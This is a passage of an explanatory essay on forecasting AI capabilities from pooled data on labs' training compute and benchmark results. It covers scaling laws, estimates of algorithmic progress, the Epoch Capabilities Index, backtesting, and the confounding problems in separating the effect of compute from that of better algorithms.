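# How reliable are AI forecasts made from pooled data on labs' compute and results?

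## What the panels contain and how a forecast is made from them

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence are based on tables that pool data on language models from several labs over several years. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Each row of the table lists one model's lab, its release date, the computation or money used to train it, and its result on some test. Statisticians call a table that follows the same units over time a panel. Here the units are the labs, since each model appears only once.

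A forecaster uses the panel to split past improvement into the part that came from training models with more computation and the part that came from better methods, which produce a better model from the same amount of computation. The forecaster estimates how much each part contributes in a year, projects both, and adds them. The split can be wrong for several reasons, one of which is that labs decide how much computation to buy knowing how good their methods are.

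### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a lab's chips carry out while training a model. Analysts often work it out from two other quantities. The first, N, is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. The other, D, is the size of the training dataset in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then

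$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training data. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

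A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's performance as a function of compute, or of N and D separately. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in unseen text. Older papers usually report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and a finite dataset, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. If α were 0.3, each doubling of the parameters would cut the middle term by 19%, so each doubling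 would reduce the loss by less than the one before.

### Adding the calendar

The scaling law describes one recipe for training models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended it to cover a decade of changing recipes, and their paper is the standard example of the method. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. They supposed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, in amounts that grow exponentially with time. That gives an augmented scaling law:

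$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{\text{param}}}}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}$$

Y is the model's publication date as a decimal year, and Y₀ is a reference year. The exponents α_param and β_data correspond to α and β in the original law. The new constants, α_year and β_year, are the yearly rates at which better algorithms shrink each error term when model size and the amount of data are fixed.

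These constants give the rate at which algorithms improve. "Effective" parameters double every (α_param/α_year) × ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every (β_data/β_year) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, and the compute a lab needs to reach a fixed loss would halve in the same time.

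The term "algorithm" is very broad here. The two yearly rates include any improvement over time that did not come through N or D. Ho and colleagues note that they cannot distinguish better use of data from better data. They do exclude improvements that labs make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step.

To build the panel, the team gathered over 400 models from around 200 papers and evaluated 25 models itself. The tests used three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank. Only about 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, had the comparable perplexity, date, parameter count and dataset size that the equation needs. Including several near-identical models from one paper would make the estimates look more certain than they are, so the main analysis keeps at most three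 per paper, which removed about 50 more.

The team fitted the equation to these rows by regression, which finds the constants that bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded results. They tried around 90 variants of the equation and compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting a variant to all the models but one, predicting the result for the missing model, and repeating this for each model in turn. Their preferred variant has separate values of A and B for each text collection but uses the same exponents and yearly rates for all of them. It also sets E to zero, because E is hard to estimate precisely from the data. Its predictions account for about 91% of the variation in the held-back results.

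With this variant, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper's summary rounds this to 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. The central estimate means that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, and the interval runs from about 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best variants gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

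Ho and colleagues then compared the contributions of algorithms and compute. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their estimated rate of algorithmic progress is equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, based on an earlier estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that it doubled every six months. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute, and on a logarithmic scale slightly under two-thirds of that rise came from compute itself. A separate calculation using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added, attributes 60 to 95% of the performance gains to compute and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

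The 22,000-fold saving deserves less weight than the doubling time it is calculated from. Over ten years, the 95% interval would give savings from roughly 340-fold to 100-million-fold. Compute's share of the total would be about 70% with the smallest saving and 43% with the largest. According to the paper, no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

Another reason for caution is that an improvement may save more compute at one scale than at another, a possibility the main formula largely excludes. The team modelled the transformer, the architecture that replaced older recurrent networks after 2017, as reducing loss by a fixed proportion. They found it equivalent to 7.2 times more compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, only slightly above the 6.6 times at 10²² FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which uses training experiments, reports a much stronger dependence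 on scale. At performance levels typical of a 10¹⁵ FLOP transformer, all the innovations tested there together reduced the compute needed only about 7.9-fold relative to the LSTM, a common recurrent network. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a 2023 compute budget, the move from the LSTM to an early transformer alone would have reduced it 352-fold. The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from much smaller models, but if it is even roughly right, "compute requirements halve every eight months" is an average over scales, and the saving for a small model would differ from the saving for a frontier model.

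### From percentages to a single scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can fix software or solve a physics problem. Forecasters now mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored as a percentage. Percentages are awkward in a regression because they cannot pass 100: going from 50% to 60% and from 95% to 105% would be the same step on a straight line. The usual remedy is to convert a score p into log-odds,

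$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which has no upper or lower limit. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 90% about 2.2, and a score of 99% about 4.6. The function that converts log-odds back into a percentage is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve written σ.

Benchmarks have another drawback, which is that they wear out. Models often go from near zero to near the maximum in a year or two, and no single test covers both the models of 2023 and those of 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to join many of them together, and Epoch AI now maintains the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI compares it to the Elo ratings of chess, where players have ratings and so do chess puzzles. Each model m gets one number for its capability, C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b:

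$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The log-odds of a model's score equal the slope times the gap between the model's capability (C) and the benchmark's difficulty (D), where C and D no longer mean compute and data. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

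Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. If the same models do well on test X and badly on test Y, then Y is harder, and a new model tested only on Y can be placed on the same scale as an old one tested only on X. The 2025 paper fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four usable scores to get a value.

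The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, because shifting or stretching all the capabilities and difficulties together would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful. A model's value can move slightly when new benchmark results come in, even if its own scores have not changed.

The fit uses neither release date nor compute, so any relation between the index and either one comes from the data rather than the method. The table lists some of the models that led the index when they came out, as Epoch AI recorded them on 1 September 2026.

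| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | set by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

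Claude Fable 5 had the highest value on that date. The frontier has moved since then. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* covers the release of Claude Fable 5.2, two versions later.

The leading value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, including the earlier ones, the rate was 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, split the data by date instead and found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. Extending the current line to 1 January 2027 gives a value of 170, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next model to take the lead is 166 to 176.

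That projection uses only dates. Estimating how much of the 14 points comes from compute requires a compute figure for each model. Such figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, according to the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### The steps of a forecast

With a panel in hand, the forecast takes four steps.

1. Estimate the return to compute, which is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in training compute with algorithms held fixed.
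2. Estimate the yearly algorithmic gain, which is how much better a model trained a year later does with the same compute.
3. Project training compute, normally by assuming that it keeps growing at its past rate. A doubling every six months means fourfold growth each year.
4. Multiply the return by the projected growth in compute, add the algorithmic gain, and convert the total back into a score.

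In the simplest version a single regression supplies both estimates:

$$\text{log-odds} = a + r\,\log_{10} C + g\,t + \text{error}$$

C is again training compute, t is the release date in years, r is the return to a tenfold increase in compute, and g is the yearly algorithmic gain. The constant a sets the starting level, and the error is whatever the formula misses about a particular model.

Suppose the regression gives r = 0.8 and g = 0.3, and the best current model scores 50% on some benchmark, which is a log-odds of 0. Fourfold annual growth in compute is about 0.6 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.60), so compute adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the log-odds in a year. Algorithms add 0.30, for a total of 0.78, which the sigmoid converts to a score of about 69%. After two years the log-odds would be 1.56 and the score about 83%. The second year adds fewer percentage points than the first, even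 though the log-odds rise by the same amount.

The same two coefficients also give an estimate of algorithmic progress in the form the 2024 paper used. Since 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, a year of better algorithms has the same effect on the score as multiplying compute by 10^0.375, or about 2.4. The compute needed for a fixed score would then halve about every ten months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues worked in steps instead of fitting everything at once. To hold algorithms fixed, they compared models within families, which are sets of models of different sizes that one lab trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Within each family they measured the slope, k, of capability against the natural logarithm of compute. The average slope was 0.168 in the paper's original units, in which the frontier advanced by 0.55 a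 year. They then subtracted k times log compute from each model's capability to get a measure of algorithm quality, which rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a roughly sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, more than twice the central rate in the 2024 paper.

The estimate depends heavily on which family k comes from. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from the paper. The last two are calculated using step 3's fourfold growth in compute, which multiplies k by ln 4, or 1.39.

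| Family used for k | k | Algorithmic gain per year | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute's gain per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 0.17 | 0.57 |

When the statistical uncertainty in each row is included, the compute needed could fall by anywhere from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year. The paper describes the LLaMA 3.1 figure as more doubtful than the other two, but reports no strong reason to drop it. Yet the totals in the last column barely differ, and all are close to the observed 0.55. This is almost guaranteed, because algorithm quality is defined as what remains after subtracting compute's contribution, so a lower k reduces compute's contribution and raises that of algorithms by roughly the same amount.

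## Which forecasts need a causal estimate

In 2025, Ho and colleagues used three LLaMA families to estimate how much improvement came from compute and how much from algorithms. The split differed considerably between families, but the total was almost the same. Forecasters can extend the total even if the split is doubtful, but they need a reliable split to predict what would happen if labs stopped buying more compute, because the answer depends on how much of the past improvement came from compute.

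### Three questions about compute

Forecasters use the same panel to answer three questions.

1. What happens if past trends continue? A trend forecast assumes that compute and algorithms will keep growing together as they have, and extends the result.
2. What does more compute do if algorithms stay the same? This is the direct effect of compute, which the return r in the regression should measure.
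3. What does more compute do in total? A lab with more chips can train bigger models. It can also run more experiments, some of which lead to better algorithms, and other labs may then adopt them. The total effect includes all of these gains.

Conditional forecasts, which predict what happens if compute departs from its past path, need a causal estimate, while trend forecasts do not. Whether a conditional forecast needs the direct or the total effect of compute depends on the scenario. If a government capped the size of individual training runs but left research alone, the forecast would need the direct effect. If a chip shortage hit the whole industry, labs would also run fewer experiments, so the forecast would need the total effect.

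König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a definition that makes the direct effect precise. A training recipe, ψ, is everything a developer controls when training a model, including the architecture, the data and the settings. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe, and y is an outcome such as a benchmark score. The effect of the treatment is then

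$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[\,y(a) \mid \psi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y(\varnothing) \mid \psi\,]$$

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and 𝔼 is the average over random variation between training runs. If the change is to use ten times the compute and the rest of the recipe stays the same, τ is the direct effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

Measuring τ for a frontier model would require training it many times with and without the change, which no lab can afford. Comparing models in a panel is cheaper, but those models differ in much besides compute. The total effect is even harder to fit into this definition, because its treatment applies to a lab's whole budget and the extra compute changes the later recipes of both the lab and its competitors.

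### Why holding algorithms fixed leaves out part of the total effect

Suppose a lab doubles its compute, uses some of it for experiments, finds a better training method and releases a better model. Statisticians call the training method a mediator, because part of the extra compute's effect on the model comes through it.

A regression that controls for algorithm quality compares models with equally good algorithms, so it leaves out any gain that compute produced by improving the algorithms. This is the right comparison for estimating the direct effect of compute, but it underestimates the total effect whenever experiments lead to useful discoveries.

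Leaving algorithm quality out of the regression doesn't solve the problem, because labs with better algorithms may also buy more compute or find it easier to raise the money for it. The estimate of compute's effect would then include gains that came from better algorithms. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises when a factor influences both the supposed cause and the result.

The benefits of discoveries that spread between labs are harder to estimate. Many panel regressions include period effects, which are separate constants for each year or quarter. These remove anything that raises or lowers all models' results in the same period. They are useful if a benchmark changes or a new public dataset helps every lab, but they also remove the benefits of shared discoveries.

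A regression on pooled data can miss part of compute's effect. Suppose that ten times more compute at every lab would raise the log-odds of a score by 0.8 directly, by 0.2 through discoveries that each lab keeps to itself, and by 0.3 through discoveries that spread to everyone, for a total of 1.3. If one lab has long had ten times the compute of another, their log-odds in the same year differ by only 1.0, because both labs have the shared discoveries. A regression with a constant for each year therefore estimates an effect of 1.0, and the other 0.3 is included in the constants. If the regression also controls for each lab's algorithm quality, the estimate falls to 0.8.

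A straight-line time trend, such as the term g·t in the basic regression, can also absorb shared discoveries if they accumulate steadily. Some of the estimated algorithmic progress may therefore be a delayed return on compute, so g can't be assumed to equal the rate of progress that would continue if all compute stopped growing.

Spillovers of this kind break a standard assumption of causal inference called no interference, which is that treating one unit doesn't change the outcomes of the others. König and colleagues give the example of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The assumption fails if one developer's use of Muon changes how well another developer's model would do. König and colleagues add that most studies of existing models take the simplest approach, which is to treat the association they find as the causal effect. For compute, that approach would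 require that labs learn nothing from one another's experiments.

### Two splits that fit the same trend

In the worked example, compute grew fourfold a year, or by 0.6 orders of magnitude. With r = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the log-odds rose by 0.78 a year.

A rival model with r = 0.5 and g = 0.48 has a yearly total of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.48, which is also 0.78. The two models give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing fourfold a year, but their forecasts differ if it grows at any other rate. The table shows each model's prediction after two years, starting from a score of 50%.

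| Growth in compute | r = 0.8, g = 0.30 | r = 0.5, g = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 72% |
| Twofold a year | 75% | 78% |
| Fourfold a year, as before | 83% | 83% |
| Tenfold a year | 90% | 88% |

With compute frozen, the first model's log-odds rise by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the rival's by 2 × 0.48 = 0.96. The resulting gap of seven percentage points between their forecasts looks larger when expressed as a delay. On the old trend, the score reaches 83% in two years. With compute frozen, reaching 83% takes 5.2 years in the first model and about 3.3 in the rival.

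The gap in log-odds between any two models that fit the same past trend is

$$(r_1 - r_2)\,(c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}})\,T$$

where c_old and c_new are the past and future yearly growth in compute, in orders of magnitude, and T is the number of years. When compute stays on its old path, the middle bracket is zero and an error in r makes no difference. The further compute departs from that path, and the longer it does so, the more the error matters. Its direction also depends on the scenario. A forecaster who overestimates r will expect too much harm from a slowdown and too much benefit from an acceleration.

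A biased split can therefore distort a conditional forecast without harming a trend forecast. The trend forecast depends instead on past correlations persisting. Compute has to keep growing at about its old rate, and everything that has grown alongside it, such as research staff and the quality of training data, has to keep pace. If labs kept buying compute at the old rate but ran out of good ideas, a trend forecast would fail.

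Both predictions in the table's first row also assume that algorithms keep improving at their past rate while compute stays constant. If part of that improvement depended on growth in the compute available for experiments, both predictions are too high.

A conditional forecast needs an r that passes tests a trend forecast can partly avoid. König and colleagues adapt four types of validity from the social sciences, and each can be used to question a return to compute estimated from pooled data.

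- Statistical validity: is the estimate close to the one that unlimited data of the same kind would give? Few large models come with full documentation, so samples are often small.
- Internal validity: does the estimate reflect cause and effect? Newer models do more with a given amount of compute, but their training data as well as their architectures have changed over the years, and developers increasingly choose data that resemble the benchmarks.
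- External validity: does the effect apply to the model in the forecast? A pooled estimate is an average over many recipes, and the next frontier model may respond to compute differently.
- Construct validity: if the researcher has substituted one quantity for another, such as spending for compute, is it still the same question?

Some researchers regard weak internal validity as the main threat to studies that rely on existing models. Pooling data from different model families can make an estimate more precise but less relevant to any one family. A trend forecast doesn't need internal validity, because it makes no claim about causes, but it still needs enough data, a suitable measure of capability and a future that resembles the past.

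### How well trend forecasts have done

A backtest checks a forecasting method on results that were not used to fit it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) ran one in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, testing whether the results of weaker models could predict those of stronger ones. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. They then used a sigmoid curve to relate these combinations to performance on another task.

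The team fitted the curve to 47 models that had used no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and tested it on 30 that had used more. Earlier researchers had called some of the tasks emergent because performance on them seemed to jump without warning as models grew. For tasks where this cutoff still made prediction too easy, such as arithmetic, the team lowered it to a quarter of that value. The curves predicted the stronger models' results accurately. The same method had much larger errors when it used training compute instead of the benchmark combinations.

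Ruan and colleagues think compute did worse because model families differ in how efficiently they use it, so the same amount can correspond to quite different levels of capability. Within a single family, the first combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which accounted for over 90% of its variation.

They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before the next models came out. By September they could test the formulas on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the formulas again did well. Publishing them first protects against a common weakness of backtests, where researchers can adjust a method until it fits results they already know.

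Still, the method needs a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its score on a new one, so the model must already exist. Its success is good evidence that abilities rise together, but it is not evidence about when a model with a given ability will arrive or how much of that ability came from compute.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods that can forecast further ahead. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four used one of these to predict a general measure of ability, then converted that into a score. The measure was either the first principal component (PC-1) or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

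The test used 38 models, sorted by release date and divided into four groups of about equal size. Each method was fitted to the oldest group and tested on the next, then fitted to the two oldest and tested on the third, and so on. The errors below are root mean square errors over six benchmarks, for frontier models only. An error of 0.1 means a prediction was typically off by about ten percentage points.

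| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

A variable can be an excellent basis for a trend forecast without having any causal effect. The two best methods start from the release date, though Pimpale and colleagues see no inherent reason why it should influence performance. They suggest that it works because it summarizes growing compute and improving algorithms, especially at the frontier. In a separate test that covered all the models and predicted scores directly, release date had the largest error of four predictors, 0.146 against 0.102 for compute. That makes sense because a small model can have the same release date as a frontier model but far less compute.

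The three decimal places overstate how certain the ranking of the six methods is, because there were few frontier models and some test windows lasted only two months. The backtest also could not cover the agent benchmarks that the team most wanted to forecast. For January 2026, the team predicted a score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, of 54% with only simple tools and prompts and 87% with the best set-ups. This 33-point gap is several times the error in the backtest, and it comes from the software around the model, which a table of compute and dates does not record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% with the team's own set-up and 62% with the best public one.

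Two-month tests are also unlikely to include a change in how labs build models. Ho and colleagues deliberately tested a forecast across such a change. They fitted a straight line to the leading capability scores up to the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and extended it for a year. They describe this choice of date as in some sense maximally pessimistic. The line ended up slightly below the actual scores, and every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

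The size of the shortfall depends on the trend line used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the Epoch Capabilities Index in the summer of 2024 with 130 points. Epoch AI later estimated that scores rose by 8 points a year before April 2024, and extending that pace gives about 139 points for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 that month. The 11-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the faster pace that followed April 2024.

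Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to earlier AI models, measured its errors on later ones, and repeated this with longer and longer fitting periods. The main comparison used forecasts six months ahead. On three of the four capability measures, progress had sped up, and two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the trend best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

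The pair of lines relies on hindsight, since nobody could have drawn one for reasoning models before any existed. Several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and labs can easily train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

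The trend has held up well in 2026. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the frontier was growing by 0.55 a year in their paper's original units, or about 13 points a year on the current index. Starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, that rate gives 161 for early June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 162.5, and 161 is within Epoch AI's 90% interval for it. This is a fairer test than fitting a line to the 2026 models, because the rate was estimated before they existed. But the test covers only ten months, and no new kind of model disrupted the trend in that time, as reasoning models had before.

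### What a backtest should hold out

A common way to test a regression is to remove some AI models at random and predict their results from the rest. This makes a forecast look more reliable than it is. If the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 is in the test set, the 8-billion and 405-billion versions are probably still in the data used to fit the regression. The same lab released all three in the same month and trained them in much the same way, so predicting the missing result only requires interpolating between known ones.

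The same weakness affects the 91% figure from the 2024 study of algorithmic progress by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, because when a model was left out of the fit, closely related models from the same paper were often still included. The figure is a reasonable measure of how well the equation describes 2012 to 2023 but a poor guide to how well it would have predicted 2024.

A forecast should be tested in the way it will be used. For a trend forecast, the test is to hold out all models after some date, which directly checks whether past correlations persist. For a lab that is new to the panel or publishes little, the test is to hold out every model from one lab at a time. If some of a lab's models stay in the data, the regression can capture that lab's unusual efficiency, which then helps predict the held-out models.

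The inputs also have to date from before the cutoff. Pimpale and colleagues recalculated PC-1 for each test from the data available at its cutoff. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs the same care because its values for old models can shift when newer results come in. Someone who tests a forecast of 2024 using today's values for 2023 models is including a little information from after the cutoff.

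Backtests cannot show whether r is 0.8 or 0.5. With compute growing fourfold a year, the two models in the worked example would predict frontier results equally well, however many later dates the test held out. Small models released later could distinguish them, because these combine new algorithms with little compute. But that would only show which r better describes the differences between small and large models, and those differences may partly reflect better algorithms at the labs that train large models. A good backtest therefore supports using a method for trend forecasts, but it gives little support to the method's forecasts of a slowdown.

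### Forecasting a slowdown in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a conditional forecast and states its assumptions. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric devised by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

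Their first equation makes the horizon H depend on training compute C and algorithm quality Q:

$$H = F(QC)$$

Doubling Q is worth as much as doubling C. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto Q^{1-\delta} X^{\lambda}$$

X is the compute that labs use for experiments, and λ measures how strongly progress speeds up with more experiments. Because the constant δ is positive, proportional improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. Economists use an equation of the same form to model how research produces new ideas.

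Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d\ln H}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d\ln C}{dt} + \frac{d\ln Q}{dt}\right)$$

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more compute with algorithms fixed. It is the direct effect.

Dividing the second equation by Q shows that the growth rate of algorithm quality is proportional to X^λ/Q^δ. If X grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant level, which requires its top and bottom to grow equally fast. Algorithm quality must then grow λ/δ times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent rates half of the adjustment takes only months, so they ignore the transition. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's total research compute, K. The result is

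$$\frac{d\ln H}{dt} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\delta}\right)\frac{d\ln K}{dt}$$

The horizon and total compute have both grown at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

This forecast does not use an estimated split between compute and algorithms, because the second equation attributes all algorithmic progress to compute. The whole multiplier is past growth in the horizon divided by past growth in compute. In the worked example, the same rule would leave the score at 50% when compute stops growing, compared with 65% and 72% in the two models that let algorithms improve on their own. In practice the gains would fade gradually, because constant experimental compute would still produce some new ideas.

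The direct effect of compute is much smaller than the total effect here. The paper's estimate of γ within families of models is about 0.454, so ten times more training compute with the same algorithms multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. At OpenAI, the horizon and total research compute have grown at nearly the same rate. If the model is right, ten times more research compute therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer once algorithms have had time to improve.

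To make the forecast, the team combined its reconstruction of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 with the company's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported by the news outlet The Information. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 level. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, four years later than on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

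The evidence for a constant γ comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that come in several sizes. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and fitted a single slope to 30 data points. Within each family and benchmark, that slope accounted for 91% of the variation in the horizon, or 95% when they adjusted for the ratio of training data to model size. The curve flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive. Allowing for the flattening raised the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

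This test supports the first equation, about the direct effect. It provides no evidence on whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, because algorithms are the same throughout a family. The paper also uses γ to estimate how fast algorithms have improved, by subtracting compute's contribution from the growth of the horizon. The estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

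The second equation is the weakest part of the argument because it leaves out researchers. It therefore rules out a future in which AI systems do much of the research and improve algorithms rapidly without more compute. The paper acknowledges this and tests a version that includes human staff. Using estimates for OpenAI, where staff grew 1.6-fold a year, that version predicts that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

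That small change depends on research labour continuing to grow slowly. If AI systems made the effective research workforce grow about sevenfold a year, the horizon would grow as fast as before even with compute growth halved, according to a simple calculation using the paper's estimates and a starting rate of fourfold compute growth a year. The calculation assumes that researchers can make up for scarce compute, which is the point in dispute. If experiments are a hard limit on progress, extra researchers would help much less.

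The forecast relates OpenAI's results to OpenAI's compute alone, but other labs were also expanding over the same years, and some of their discoveries probably reached OpenAI. The historical ratio therefore attributes to OpenAI's compute some progress that other labs' compute helped to produce. If OpenAI alone slowed down, it could keep learning from its competitors, and the delays would be shorter than projected. The projected delays are a better estimate for a slowdown across the whole industry.

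## Labs choose compute knowing how good their algorithms are

Before a lab decides how much compute to use for a large training run, it tries its methods on small ones, so it chooses with a good idea of how well they work. The panel does not record that knowledge, so a regression cannot control for it.

### The same problem in economics

Economists met this problem when they began to estimate production functions, formulas that relate a firm's output to inputs such as labour and machinery. Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*, warned against treating a firm's inputs as independent variables. The reason is that a firm's productivity influences how much of each input it chooses to buy, which Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers credit them with pointing out first. Economists call the resulting error "transmission bias".

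Suppose two bakeries sell bread at the same price and pay the same wages. At each, output rises with the square root of the number of bakers, so four times as many bakers make twice as much bread. One bakery has a better oven, which doubles the output of any given staff. If both maximize profit, the bakery with the better oven hires four times as many bakers and makes four times as much bread. Someone who compared the two without knowing about the oven would conclude that output is proportional to staff, even though quadrupling the staff at either bakery would only double its output.

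Statisticians call this kind of confounding omitted-variable bias, because the comparison leaves out the factor, here the oven, that influences both staff and output.

Economists have not found an easy solution to this problem. Griliches and Mairesse report in *Production Functions* that researchers who tried to avoid it had moved to "thinner and thinner slices of data", which made other problems worse.

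### Letting algorithms differ between labs

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill applies the argument to the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. In their equation, the quality of algorithms depends only on the date. Taken literally, this means every lab has equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than university researchers.

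The note therefore adds a term for each model. The factor by which algorithms multiply the value of a model's training data becomes

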